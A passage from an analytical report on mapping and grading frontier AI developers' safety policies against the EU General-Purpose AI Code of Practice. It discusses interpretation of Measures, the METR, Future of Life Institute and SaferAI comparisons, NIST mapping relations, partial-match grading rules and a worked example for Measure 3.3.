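Read literally, the Code requires some way to measure whether a model has reached the tier. A tier defined by a score on a named test has an obvious measure, but a tier such as "gives substantial help to novices" does not. It is unclear from the literal reading whether a tier needs a number.

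The surrounding text suggests that tiers need not be quantitative. Measure 3.4 allows qualitative estimates of risk, with labels such as "moderate" or "critical", and Measure 4.1 allows tiers to incorporate risk estimates. The drafters also used the word "quantitative" elsewhere but chose a different one here. This seems a stronger argument than the opposing one, that they would have explicitly permitted qualitative tiers if they had wanted them.

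The tiers are meant to help a company decide whether to proceed. A tier can do this only if people looking at the same evidence would usually agree on whether the model has reached it. *Effet utile* supports the same conclusion, because the condition would have little effect if any description of a danger counted as measurable.

These arguments support a practical version of row 2: "For each tier, the company states what evidence would show that a model has reached it." The evidence could be a test score or the judgement of an expert panel following a set procedure. This version is still an interpretation, and a stricter analyst could insist on numbers. Printing the Code's wording beside the analyst's version lets readers see the difference.

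The surrounding text matters just as much for Measure 8.1, the report's main subject. The Measure sets out four responsibilities that a company must assign, then describes a detailed arrangement under which the Measure is "presumed to be fulfilled". Under this arrangement, for example, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. A company that gives both jobs to one person loses the presumption but may still comply in another way, so a row that treated the separation as compulsory would be wrong. Similarly, any rows an analyst takes from the Commission report's checklist for Measure 8.1 are worth labelling as recommendations.

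### Meanings that are still changing

In their statement on the final text, the drafters urged the AI Office to give ongoing guidance on how to comply with the Code as the technology develops. Some of this guidance now happens in the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to implement the Code.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks. These clauses let a company consider moving ahead with more capable models because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe ones. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

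The phrase "marginal risk" does not appear in the Code's safety chapter. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if it has determined that the model's risks are acceptable, with no exception for competition. Before the meeting, an analyst could reasonably have marked any marginal-risk clause as conflicting with the Code. The AI Office seems more lenient, since it accepts that a framework can include such a clause if the company limits it tightly. A better row would now cover when the clause applies and what safeguards come with it. However, a remark at a meeting, reported second-hand, is fairly weak authority. It does not override Measure 4.2, and the company would still have to show that the risks were acceptable.

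The rules for outside evaluators are also still developing. The Glossary requires an "independent external" evaluator to have no financial dependence on the signatory, but it does not specify whether a firm that earns much of its income from testing one company's models counts as dependent on that company. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission).

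Measure 1.1's requirement for forecasts is also open to interpretation. A company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, but the Code does not limit how wide the range can be. A forecast of "between one and ten years" would meet the requirement as written but do little to help the AI Office prepare. Until there is firm guidance on a requirement like this, a crosswalk should state which interpretation it uses and when the analyst last checked for a newer one.

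### Text, Model Report or conduct

Each row also needs a label for what would satisfy it, because a public policy can settle only some of the requirements.

A framework can satisfy some of the requirements by its text. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe the company's process for updating it, so a description that covers what the Measure requires satisfies this row. Rows 1 and 2 of Measure 4.1, on capabilities and measurability, are similar.

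Other requirements can be met only in a Model Report. Measure 7.2, for example, requires the company to justify accepting a particular model's risks, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company may have written its general policy before the model existed, so the policy can at most contain a promise to produce this justification.

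A company can satisfy Measure 4.2 only through its conduct. It complies by holding back or restricting a model whose risks it has not found acceptable, and by dealing with those risks before it proceeds. The sentence "We will not release a model with unacceptable risks" in a company's policy is a promise to comply, and the company would still break the Measure if it later released such a model.

A single Measure can mix these kinds of requirement. In Measure 4.1, a company defines its tiers in text, applies the safety margin through conduct, and reports the details of that margin in the Model Report. Commitment 1 is similarly split between Measure 1.1, which requires a company to describe its processes, and Measure 1.2, which requires it to carry them out. One paragraph in a policy might fully match Measure 1.1 but only state an intention to follow Measure 1.2. For rows that depend on a Model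 Report or on conduct, "commitment found in the policy" is a more accurate verdict than "met".

### Does splitting turn the Code into a checklist?

Splitting the Code this finely could defeat its purpose. The recitals call for proportionate measures and for interpreting the Code in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A table with hundreds of rows might favor a company that has written a sentence for each row over one that has found a better way to control a serious danger. It would also give more space to topics the drafters described at length. Measure 3.5 could fill a page with rows about monitoring and evaluators, while Measure 5.1, the only Measure on safety mitigations, might produce two or three rows.

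The Code gives this objection some support. One recital recognises companies that can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient alternative means. Measure 6.2 lets companies replace many of the listed security techniques if the alternatives achieve the same objectives. An analyst who gave each technique its own row would penalise companies for using alternatives that the Code allows.

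But a grader who doesn't split the requirements still makes the detailed judgements, and nobody else can check them. A reader who sees "partial match" for Measure 4.1 cannot tell whether the company lacks a safety margin or has no tiers at all. The Code also contains many specific duties that have little to do with proportionality. For example, a signatory must give the AI Office access to an updated Framework within five business days of confirming it, and a checklist works well for tracking that. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 combines purpose-based interpretation with a detailed checklist, so the two are at least compatible.

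Much of the danger comes from splitting requirements further than the Code does. If the Code requires "appropriate" safeguards and then gives examples, the row should stop at "appropriate" and leave the examples in a note. For security, the row should state the objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying of a model, and any technique that achieves it should count. A company that takes a different route could be given a verdict of "met by other means" if it provides evidence that the route works. The recital on alternative means puts the burden of showing this on the company.

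It also helps to write the purpose of each Measure above its rows and, once the rows are filled in, to ask whether the company's approach as a whole would achieve that purpose. For Measure 4.1, the question is whether the tiers could ever lead the company to stop. A policy could satisfy every row about the form of its tiers and still set the limit so high that no foreseeable model would reach it.

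Even a perfect set of rows would not settle whether a developer complies with the AI Act, because the Code's stated objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Zacherl (2025), one of the Code's vice-chairs, reproduces these objectives in *Code of Practice*.

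## Ways of pairing company text with the Code

Once the Code's requirements are in separate rows, the analyst has to put company text beside them. Methods for doing this differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from the Code or from the companies' policies, and in what goes into each cell.

### Starting from the companies' policies

METR's *Common Elements* starts from the frontier safety policies of twelve developers and identifies nine elements that many of them share. For each one, it lists the policies that include that element and quotes passages from them. The December 2025 edition adds relevant guidance from the Code and from California's SB 53. In the section on capability thresholds, for example, the text of Measure 4.1 follows the company excerpts.

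The counts are as follows:

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) | Policies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
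| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that brings out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

METR looked for nine elements in 12 policies and found 89 of the 108 possible matches. Six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contains only four.

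This design shows which topics have become standard in the industry and which the policies cover least. The least-covered topic here is how hard a company tries, during testing, to bring out what its model can do. A company that does not try hard may conclude that a dangerous model is safe, and five of the twelve policies have no text on this.

But a count of this kind can't measure the quality of the text. Microsoft describes its capability thresholds as qualitative and defends them as more flexible, while xAI's policy sets quantitative ones. METR correctly counts both companies as having thresholds. Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be measurable, though, and METR leaves readers to decide whether Microsoft's are.

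The count also doesn't show which risks the thresholds cover. METR's separate table of the dangers each policy addresses includes harmful manipulation for only one of the nine policies with capability thresholds, Google DeepMind's. The Code requires tiers for that risk, so a policy can get a "yes" for thresholds and still have a clear gap.

None of this is really a fault in METR's work. METR published the first edition in August 2024, eleven months before the final Code, to describe what the policies had in common. It presents the Code's text as "relevant regulatory guidance" and does not judge whether any company meets it, so it would be a mistake to read the table as a compliance score.

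### Starting from the Code

The Future of Life Institute's tables put official provisions in the first column and evidence about each company in the others. This layout works well in a late-2025 table on outside testing, where the first column summarises the Code's rules on independent external evaluators. These evaluators must have adequate access to the model, information, time and other resources, which can include access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

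The company cells contain enough detail to show differences that a table of ticks would hide. OpenAI gave some outside testers of GPT-5 a version with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests, and the longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind gave testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro up to five weeks, but the deepest access it offered was to the ordinary model with the filters switched off. OpenAI's testers therefore had deeper access but less time.

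The table contains no verdicts, however. The Institute does not state whether three weeks is adequate, or whether switching off filters is enough.

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index adds grades, but it does not grade companies against the Code. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff gathered the evidence, and seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade for each domain, although not every expert graded every domain. The Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. It averaged the experts' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the domain scores for an overall score. It keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

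| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Safety Frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The overall grade covers many topics that have little to do with the Code's safety chapter, such as military use of AI, user privacy and each company's strategy for existential risk. Signing the Code is itself one of the 37 indicators. The Safety Frameworks grade is closer to the subject of a crosswalk, but here too the Institute tells its experts to treat the Code as one of several reference points. The Institute says the mapping "does not prescribe grading thresholds or function as an official rubric", and nobody outside the panel can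 trace Google DeepMind's C to a particular Measure.

The rows in the Safety Frameworks tables don't come from the Code either. The Institute took them from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, and then matched provisions of the Code and of US state laws to them. The row on turning a company's risk tolerance into concrete thresholds lists only US state laws, although Measure 4.1's requirement for measurable tiers addresses the same issue. The row on continuous monitoring lists no provisions, although Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. A reader who treated the first column as a full list of the Code's requirements would miss both connections.

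### Writing a policy from the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) instead sets out a policy for an imagined frontier developer. It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on *Common Elements*, so it contains sections that the Code made necessary, whether or not companies had written anything similar before.

Comparing the draft with METR's list of nine elements gives a rough idea of which requirements were new. The draft has a section for the forecast of higher risk tiers that Measure 1.1 requires, with blanks for the forecast's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the assumptions behind it. METR's list does not include such a forecast.

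Another requirement without an element of its own is deciding whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. METR notes that the Code requires some process for this but does not prescribe one. It suggests three possible methods:

- Set an overall limit, such as no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
- List particular severe outcomes that the company must avoid.
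- Multiply the likelihood of each risk by its impact.

METR took these suggestions from two research papers and a US government playbook. It cited no company policies for them, which suggests that those policies contained little it could use.

In the draft, METR wrote sample tiers for three of the four mandatory risks. The cyber tier, for example, is reached by a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, METR left the tier blank and noted that the developer should define a measurable one.

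This evidence is indirect. A topic missing from METR's nine elements was probably uncommon in company policies, but one or two companies may have covered it, so an analyst would need to check each policy before recording a gap. Some of the draft's sections also describe options rather than requirements. For example, the Code lets a company do less testing on a model that is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, and METR wrote a section on how to use this option. A company that leaves out such a section gives up a way to save work but does not miss a requirement.

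The draft changed in November 2025, and METR's side-by-side comparison of the two versions includes a key that marks where the newer text comes from. Some passages come from the specific contents that Measure 1.1 requires or from the AI Act. Others come from Measure 1.1's broader requirement to describe the company's processes, or from SB 53. The rest, which include example methods and best practices, do not come directly from any of these. This form of pairing is useful because it works passage by passage, so a developer that borrows the text can tell which parts it could change most freely.

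METR also made its warnings stronger. In August, it said the draft did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. By November, it said it did not believe the draft was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so a company could apparently write a passage for every listed item and still fail to meet the commitment.

### What each direction finds

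An analyst who starts from the Code will find gaps in the policies. The Future of Life Institute, for example, looked for the assurance role in Measure 8.1 and found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. METR's broader element, "Accountability", covers many kinds of oversight and is present in all twelve policies it studied, including those of the same three companies, so the gap shows up only when the comparison uses the Code's categories.

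Starting from the company's text reveals promises that the Code does not require. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations (contract terms that stop people from criticising a company) that could discourage people from raising safety concerns. The examples in the Code's Measure 8.3, on risk culture, include protection from retaliation and reminders about the whistleblower policy, but nothing on non-disparagement. A table with rows only for the Code's requirements would leave out Anthropic's promise.

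Whether the extra promises matter depends on the purpose of the crosswalk. A regulator checking compliance can ignore them, but someone comparing how seriously companies take safety probably shouldn't. Anyone revising the Code should probably consider them too, because a promise that several companies have already made is a good candidate for a future requirement.

Working in both directions isn't hard. The analyst can fill in the Code's rows first, highlighting each sentence of the policy they use, and then put any unhighlighted commitments into a second table. Some of these will turn out to belong in a row the analyst had marked as empty.

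### Naming the relation between two clauses

Placing two clauses side by side does not show how they relate. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several styles of mapping. It was written for cybersecurity and privacy but can be adapted to other fields. The simplest style, a "concept crosswalk", records only that two items are related. METR's and the Future of Life Institute's tables are mostly concept crosswalks, since they place the Code beside company text without describing the relation.

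A more informative style borrows five relations from set theory. If A is the company's clause and B is the Code's requirement, the relations are:

- **Equal:** A and B have the same content, though not necessarily the same words.
- **Subset:** B contains everything in A and more, so the company's clause covers only part of the requirement.
- **Superset:** A contains everything in B and more, so the company promises more than the Code requires.
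- **Intersects with:** A and B overlap, but each has content that the other lacks.
- **No relationship:** A and B do not overlap.

Here is one real example of each. The Cohere text comes from METR's summary and the rest from the Future of Life Institute's.

| Relation | The Code's requirement | The company's text | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | Assess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think that its adequacy or the company's adherence has suffered (Measure 1.3, timing only) | Google DeepMind will review its framework at least once a year, and more often depending on the same two concerns | The interval and the triggers are the same |
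| **Subset** | Model how each identified risk could lead to harm (Commitment 3) | xAI models threats from biological and chemical weapons | xAI mentions no threat modelling for its other risks |
| **Superset** | Make someone responsible for overseeing risk management (Measure 8.1) | A committee of OpenAI's board oversees decisions and can reverse them | The power to reverse decisions goes beyond oversight |
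| **Intersects with** | Update the Model Report on the most capable models at least every six months and give it to the AI Office (Commitment 7) | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Both are regular accounts of risk, but only the Code requires one for the AI Office and only Anthropic promises to publish one |
| **No relationship** | Assess the risk of harmful manipulation (Appendix 1) | Cohere addresses "harmful outputs", such as illegal discrimination and insecure code | The two share little except the word "harmful" |

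"Related to" is too weak a label because it would be true of all of the first four pairs, even though xAI's text falls short of the requirement and OpenAI's exceeds it. The label would show only that Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all written something on the topic. A company's text could be marked "related to" in every row of a crosswalk without fully meeting a single requirement.

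The labels depend on the direction of comparison. xAI's "subset" would become a "superset" if the analyst described how the Code relates to the company's text. The column heading should therefore state the direction, with wording such as "Company text compared with the Code", so that readers can tell which text is narrower.

They also depend on what the analyst is comparing. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish three bases for a judgement: the wording of the two items (syntactic), their meaning (semantic), and the results of carrying them out (functional). Their example is two NIST rules that are identical except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals", and a few words are in a different order. The rules only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning, as long as the two words refer to the same people in their respective documents.

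For company policies, meaning is usually the best basis, because companies can copy the Code's wording and a policy alone can't show results.

### Where the five relations are a poor fit

Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style for documents whose clauses are mostly equal to, or contained in, one another, with relatively few that merely intersect. Company policies and the Code don't fit that description very well. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, whereas the Code's systemic risks include smaller disasters. Strictly, the board committee in the table oversees only some of the risks that Measure 8.1 covers, so the label should be "intersects with" rather than "superset". The same argument would apply to nearly every row for a voluntary policy, and readers would then learn almost nothing from the label.

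One solution is to judge each row only for the risks that both documents cover, as the table above does for OpenAI, and explain the difference in scope in the note at the top of the column. Narrower rows also help. Google DeepMind's review clause is rated "equal" only because the row is limited to timing. Comparing what the review must examine would require a separate row.

The five relations also lack one that means "conflicts with". Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its own risks with those that competitors pose. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve it. This marginal-risk clause is hard to reconcile with the text of Measure 4.2. Labelling the pair "intersects with" would be technically correct, but it would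 hide the apparent conflict, which is the most important thing about the pair.

Supportive mapping, another style in the NIST guidance, includes the relation "contrary" for items that contradict each other in some respect. An analyst could reasonably add this label to the other five. Supportive mapping also distinguishes what is integral to meeting a requirement from what is only one example of how to meet it. This distinction is useful for the optional methods that the Code lists, such as filtering training data under Measure 5.1.

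The relations also don't measure how much is missing. xAI's clause is a subset of the requirement because it covers part of one of the four mandatory risks, but a clause that covered three of the four would get the same label. The cell therefore also needs a sentence of explanation, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the reasoning behind every relation. They also advise having other experts review a sample before the main work begins, which seems especially worthwhile here because OpenAI's "superset" label changed so easily.

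### Whether anyone has graded companies against the final Code

A limited search found no published crosswalk that grades companies, clause by clause, against the final Code. A few publications come close.

In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that companies' safety practices were "below the bar set by emerging standards", including the Code. It reported that companies still failed to meet basic requirements such as independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. This is the closest thing to an overall verdict, and the complaints correspond to parts of the Code. But the Institute was summarising its reviewers' opinions of a whole industry, so the finding doesn't show which company fails which Measure.

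SaferAI grades frameworks in much more detail, but its grades do not measure compliance with the Code because the 65 criteria in its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) come from risk-management standards in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the search found no sign that it had switched to the Code's requirements.

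*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) maps 194,955 questions from public AI benchmarks, rather than company text, onto the EU's categories of systemic risk. It finds that the questions leave entire categories unexamined, and concludes that public benchmarks alone cannot provide enough evidence for the risk assessment that the Code requires. This matters for a crosswalk because a company can match the Code's text by promising to evaluate its models for every risk, while relying on tests that miss some of those risks.

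Timing may partly explain the lack of a graded crosswalk, since OpenAI did not publish its compliance document until late May 2026.

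## Grading partial matches and adding up the grades

An analyst grading companies clause by clause against the final Code would find few clear matches or clear gaps, because most company texts cover part of a requirement or cover all of it in softer terms. A workable scale has three grades: 1 if the text covers the whole requirement, 0.5 if it covers part of it, and 0 if it covers none. Graders need rules for when to give 0.5, because otherwise they can use it for anything that feels incomplete.

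### Five kinds of partial match

The rules below are one reasonable set. The Code itself contains no grading scheme.

| Kind | What the grader checks | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Whether the text leaves out risks, models or situations that the requirement covers | 0.5 if it does, with the omissions listed |
| Weaker verb | Whether the company could do nothing and still keep its word | 0 if it could and the text names nothing that would prompt it to act; otherwise 0.5 |
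| Missing method | Whether the Code sets a standard for how the company does the work | If it does, the method gets its own row: 0 if the company describes no method, 0.5 for a bare outline. If it doesn't, no deduction |
| Deferred detail | Whether the company states where and when it will supply the detail | 0.5 if it states both, otherwise 0; regrade once the detail appears |
| Added condition | Whether the Code contains the same condition | No deduction if it does; 0.5 if the promise is firm whenever the condition holds; 0, marked as a conflict, if the condition allows something the Code forbids |

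Narrower scope is the easiest kind of partial match to spot. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside audits of the company's security but not of its safeguards against misuse, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's study of twelve company policies. OpenAI would get 0.5 on a row that covered both. It would get the same grade if it had left out nearly everything in the row, so the comparison needs to list what is missing.

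A commitment's grade can depend on its verb. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed it to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In the August version, this became "we may notify". xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several other places in that revision, and SaferAI lowered its scores on outside verification, auditing, escalation and information sharing. Under the rule above, a bare "may" gets 0, because the company cannot break it. Google DeepMind made a similar change to its safety cases, from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The new wording would still get 0.5, since it names monitoring as the trigger for an update.

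A grader should check the Code's wording before deducting points. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to update their Framework "as appropriate", so a company that uses the same phrase has not weakened the requirement. The match isn't perfect, because the Code defines "appropriate" and most company policies don't, but deducting points for that would be harsh.

Policies about technology that does not exist yet often leave details for later. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months that cover its evaluations, safeguards and reasoning. The text gets 0.5 because it names a document and a schedule, and a grader can look for the missing detail in the reports.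 Anthropic has already published the first report under version 3 of the policy. By contrast, Google DeepMind's "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations", which SaferAI also quotes, comes with no date or document and would get 0.

Some requirements cannot be met in a later document. Measure 1.1, for example, requires the Framework itself to contain a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each risk tier, so a company that puts this description only in a later report does not meet the requirement.

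Conditions about competitors are the hardest to grade. An appendix to Anthropic's policy applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outside the scenarios in the appendix, it "would strongly consider" pausing. For a row on holding back unsafe models, the appendix alone would get 0.5, because the promise is firm when Anthropic is ahead. But the policy's marginal-risk clause conflicts with a strict reading of Measure 4.2, so the row gets 0. A grader who relied on the AI Office's more lenient view could defend 0.5.

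Anthropic justifies the condition by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics answer that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard becomes the standard for all of them. These arguments are relevant to whether the Code is right, but they don't change how closely the policy matches it.

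If a text falls short in two ways, it is better to give it the lower of the two grades than to multiply them. Multiplying two grades of 0.5 gives 0.25, which implies a more precise judgement than the grader made. The grader can record both problems in the reason column.

### How SaferAI scores frameworks

SaferAI's scoring method is the most detailed that anyone has applied to these policies. SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it published a score, quotes from the framework, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. One researcher gave the first scores for governance and another gave the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

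The scale has seven levels. The criterion on whether a company involves external auditors happens to illustrate six of them:

| Score | Meaning, in brief | Example: external auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned | NVIDIA |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Microsoft notes the value of learning from external review but commits to no audit |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with little detail | Cohere mentions independent penetration testing and work with outside red teams |
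| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps | OpenAI requires outside checks of its security and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps | Anthropic commissions a roughly annual review, limited to whether it followed procedures |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive | G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance |
| 100% | The highest possible standard | None on this criterion |

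The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish leaving a topic out from mentioning it in passing than to distinguish two middling texts. This seems right for policies that often leave topics out. The wording of the levels is less suited to a crosswalk, because several refer to how complete a company's "implementation" appears. SaferAI read only the frameworks, not other documents such as reports on particular models. Anyone using the scale for the Code should rewrite the levels to describe text.

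SaferAI also sets a weight for each criterion according to its own view of the criterion's importance. Four broad dimensions count for 25 percent each: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within risk identification, known risks count for 40 percent, the search for unknown risks for 20 percent, and risk modelling for 40 percent. Risk modelling then has three parts of its own:

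| Part of risk modelling | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk models for every risk | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Modelling method | 40% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 39% | 2% |
| Validation by outsiders | 20% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| **Risk modelling score** | | **29%** | **18%** | **13%** | **41%** | **31%** |

xAI's 31 percent comes almost entirely from the top and bottom rows: 20 points for its published account of how someone might make a biological or chemical weapon, 10 for outside validation, and less than 1 for method. That puts it just ahead of Anthropic. If method counted for 50 percent and published models for 30, Anthropic would lead xAI by about 28 to 26. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong.

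In a few places, SaferAI does not average scores. If a company's arrangements for outside verification of its security measures score higher than its own description and proof of them, SaferAI uses the higher score instead. The Code's recital on alternative means is similar in spirit, and a crosswalk could apply the same rule where a company meets an objective by other means.

These are the results:

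| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
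| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| *Median* | *18%* | *20%* | *21%* | *16%* | *17%* |
| *Best practices combined* | *54%* | *75%* | *54%* | *47%* | *39%* |

The last row describes an imaginary company whose framework uses the best text from any of the twelve on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where banking and aviation already provide good examples, such as board risk committees and internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices reach only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do some of what SaferAI wants. The composite shows that at least one company has been willing to write down each of these promises, but it is weaker evidence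 that a single company could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five leading developers, and SaferAI acknowledges that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI discloses this, and readers can check the published reasons for G42's scores, but its involvement is still a good reason to read those scores closely.

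These figures do not measure compliance with the Code, so Anthropic's 34 percent does not mean that it meets a third of the Code's requirements. SaferAI grades companies against risk management in other industries, and it deliberately set the standard higher than AI companies currently reach. All twelve companies scored 0 percent on one criterion, which calls for a risk tolerance expressed as a numerical probability multiplied by a numerical severity. The Code does not require this. Measure 3.4 allows qualitative estimates of risk, and Measure 4.1 bases its tiers on capabilities. The Code also includes duties towards the AI Office, such as giving it an unredacted copy of the Framework, that a general risk management standard would not contain. SaferAI notes that its criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions and suggests that future work could align the two.

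The scores are also based on older documents. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and left out the company's Frontier Compliance Framework because it considered the policy more comprehensive.

### A worked example: Measure 3.3

Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model systemic risk, which in practice means working out the steps by which a model could lead to harm. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code, the Measure has an opening sentence and three numbered points. Together with Commitment 3, which applies the analysis to each identified risk, it splits into four parts:

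1. **Coverage:** model every systemic risk the company has identified, including the mandatory four.
2. **Method:** use at least state-of-the-art modelling methods.
3. **Scenarios:** build on the risk scenarios developed under Measure 2.2.
4. **Information:** take into account what the company learned in identifying the risks and in the rest of the analysis, which includes model evaluations and monitoring after release.

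The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index presents evidence on this Measure for five companies alongside a paraphrase of the requirement. The paraphrase includes methods, scenarios and information from risk identification, but omits information from the rest of the analysis. A grader who used only the paraphrase could therefore give full marks to a company that ignores its own test results in its modelling.

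Measure 3.3 is about what companies do, but the grades below cover only what their texts say. A 1 means that the company's text contains the full commitment, not that anyone has seen the modelling. The method row covers whether the company describes a method, not whether that method is state of the art. To avoid counting the same gap twice, the last three rows apply only to the risks that the company models. The grades are illustrative. They are based on the Institute's summaries and, for Anthropic, also on version 3.4 of its policy.

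| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | **1.** Compliance framework names all four risks and includes threat modelling in its process | **0.5.** Each tracked risk needs a threat model, but manipulation is not tracked | **1.** Sets thresholds by analysing the main paths to severe harm; thresholds span all four risks | **0.5.** Covers cyber, chemical and biological risks and loss of control, but not manipulation | **0.5.** Biological and chemical weapons only |
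| **Method** | **0.5.** Promises to describe in Risk Reports how it identifies and evaluates risks | **0.** None described | **0.** None described | **0.5.** Expert workshops and causal pathways, but no modelling technique | **0.** Names its sources but no method |
| **Scenarios** | **0.5.** Thresholds describe who might do what with a model; no stated link to the modelling | **0.5.** Thresholds describe what a model could help someone do; no stated link | **0.5.** Mentions risk scenarios, but as a result of the modelling | **1.** Defines threat scenarios along each causal pathway | **0.5.** Has risk scenarios and a five-step account of weapons development; no stated link |
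| **Information** | **1.** Uses research, experts, incidents and monitoring; Risk Reports add evaluation results | **0.5.** Uses its wider risk assessment and experts; no mention of monitoring | **0.5.** Uses model characteristics and research; no mention of monitoring | **0.5.** Uses internal and outside experts; no mention of monitoring | **0.5.** Uses outside research and experts; no mention of monitoring |

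Meta, OpenAI and xAI all get 0.5 for coverage, but Meta and OpenAI each model several kinds of risk, while xAI models only part of one of the four mandatory risks. A crosswalk meant to compare companies on coverage should give each risk its own row.

The grading is most generous in the scenarios row. None of the five rules fits this row exactly, because the companies have something like scenarios and something like modelling but mostly don't connect them. The missing connection is graded here as a gap in method, but a stricter analyst could give 0 to every company except Meta.

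Reading the original policy changed one of Anthropic's grades. The Institute's summary mentions no modelling method, which would mean a 0. But Version 3.4 lists what each Risk Report will include, and the list contains the sentence "We will describe how we identify, evaluate, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The policy therefore defers the detail to a specific document with a schedule, which raises the grade to 0.5. The other four companies' policies may contain similar sentences that a short summary would leave out.

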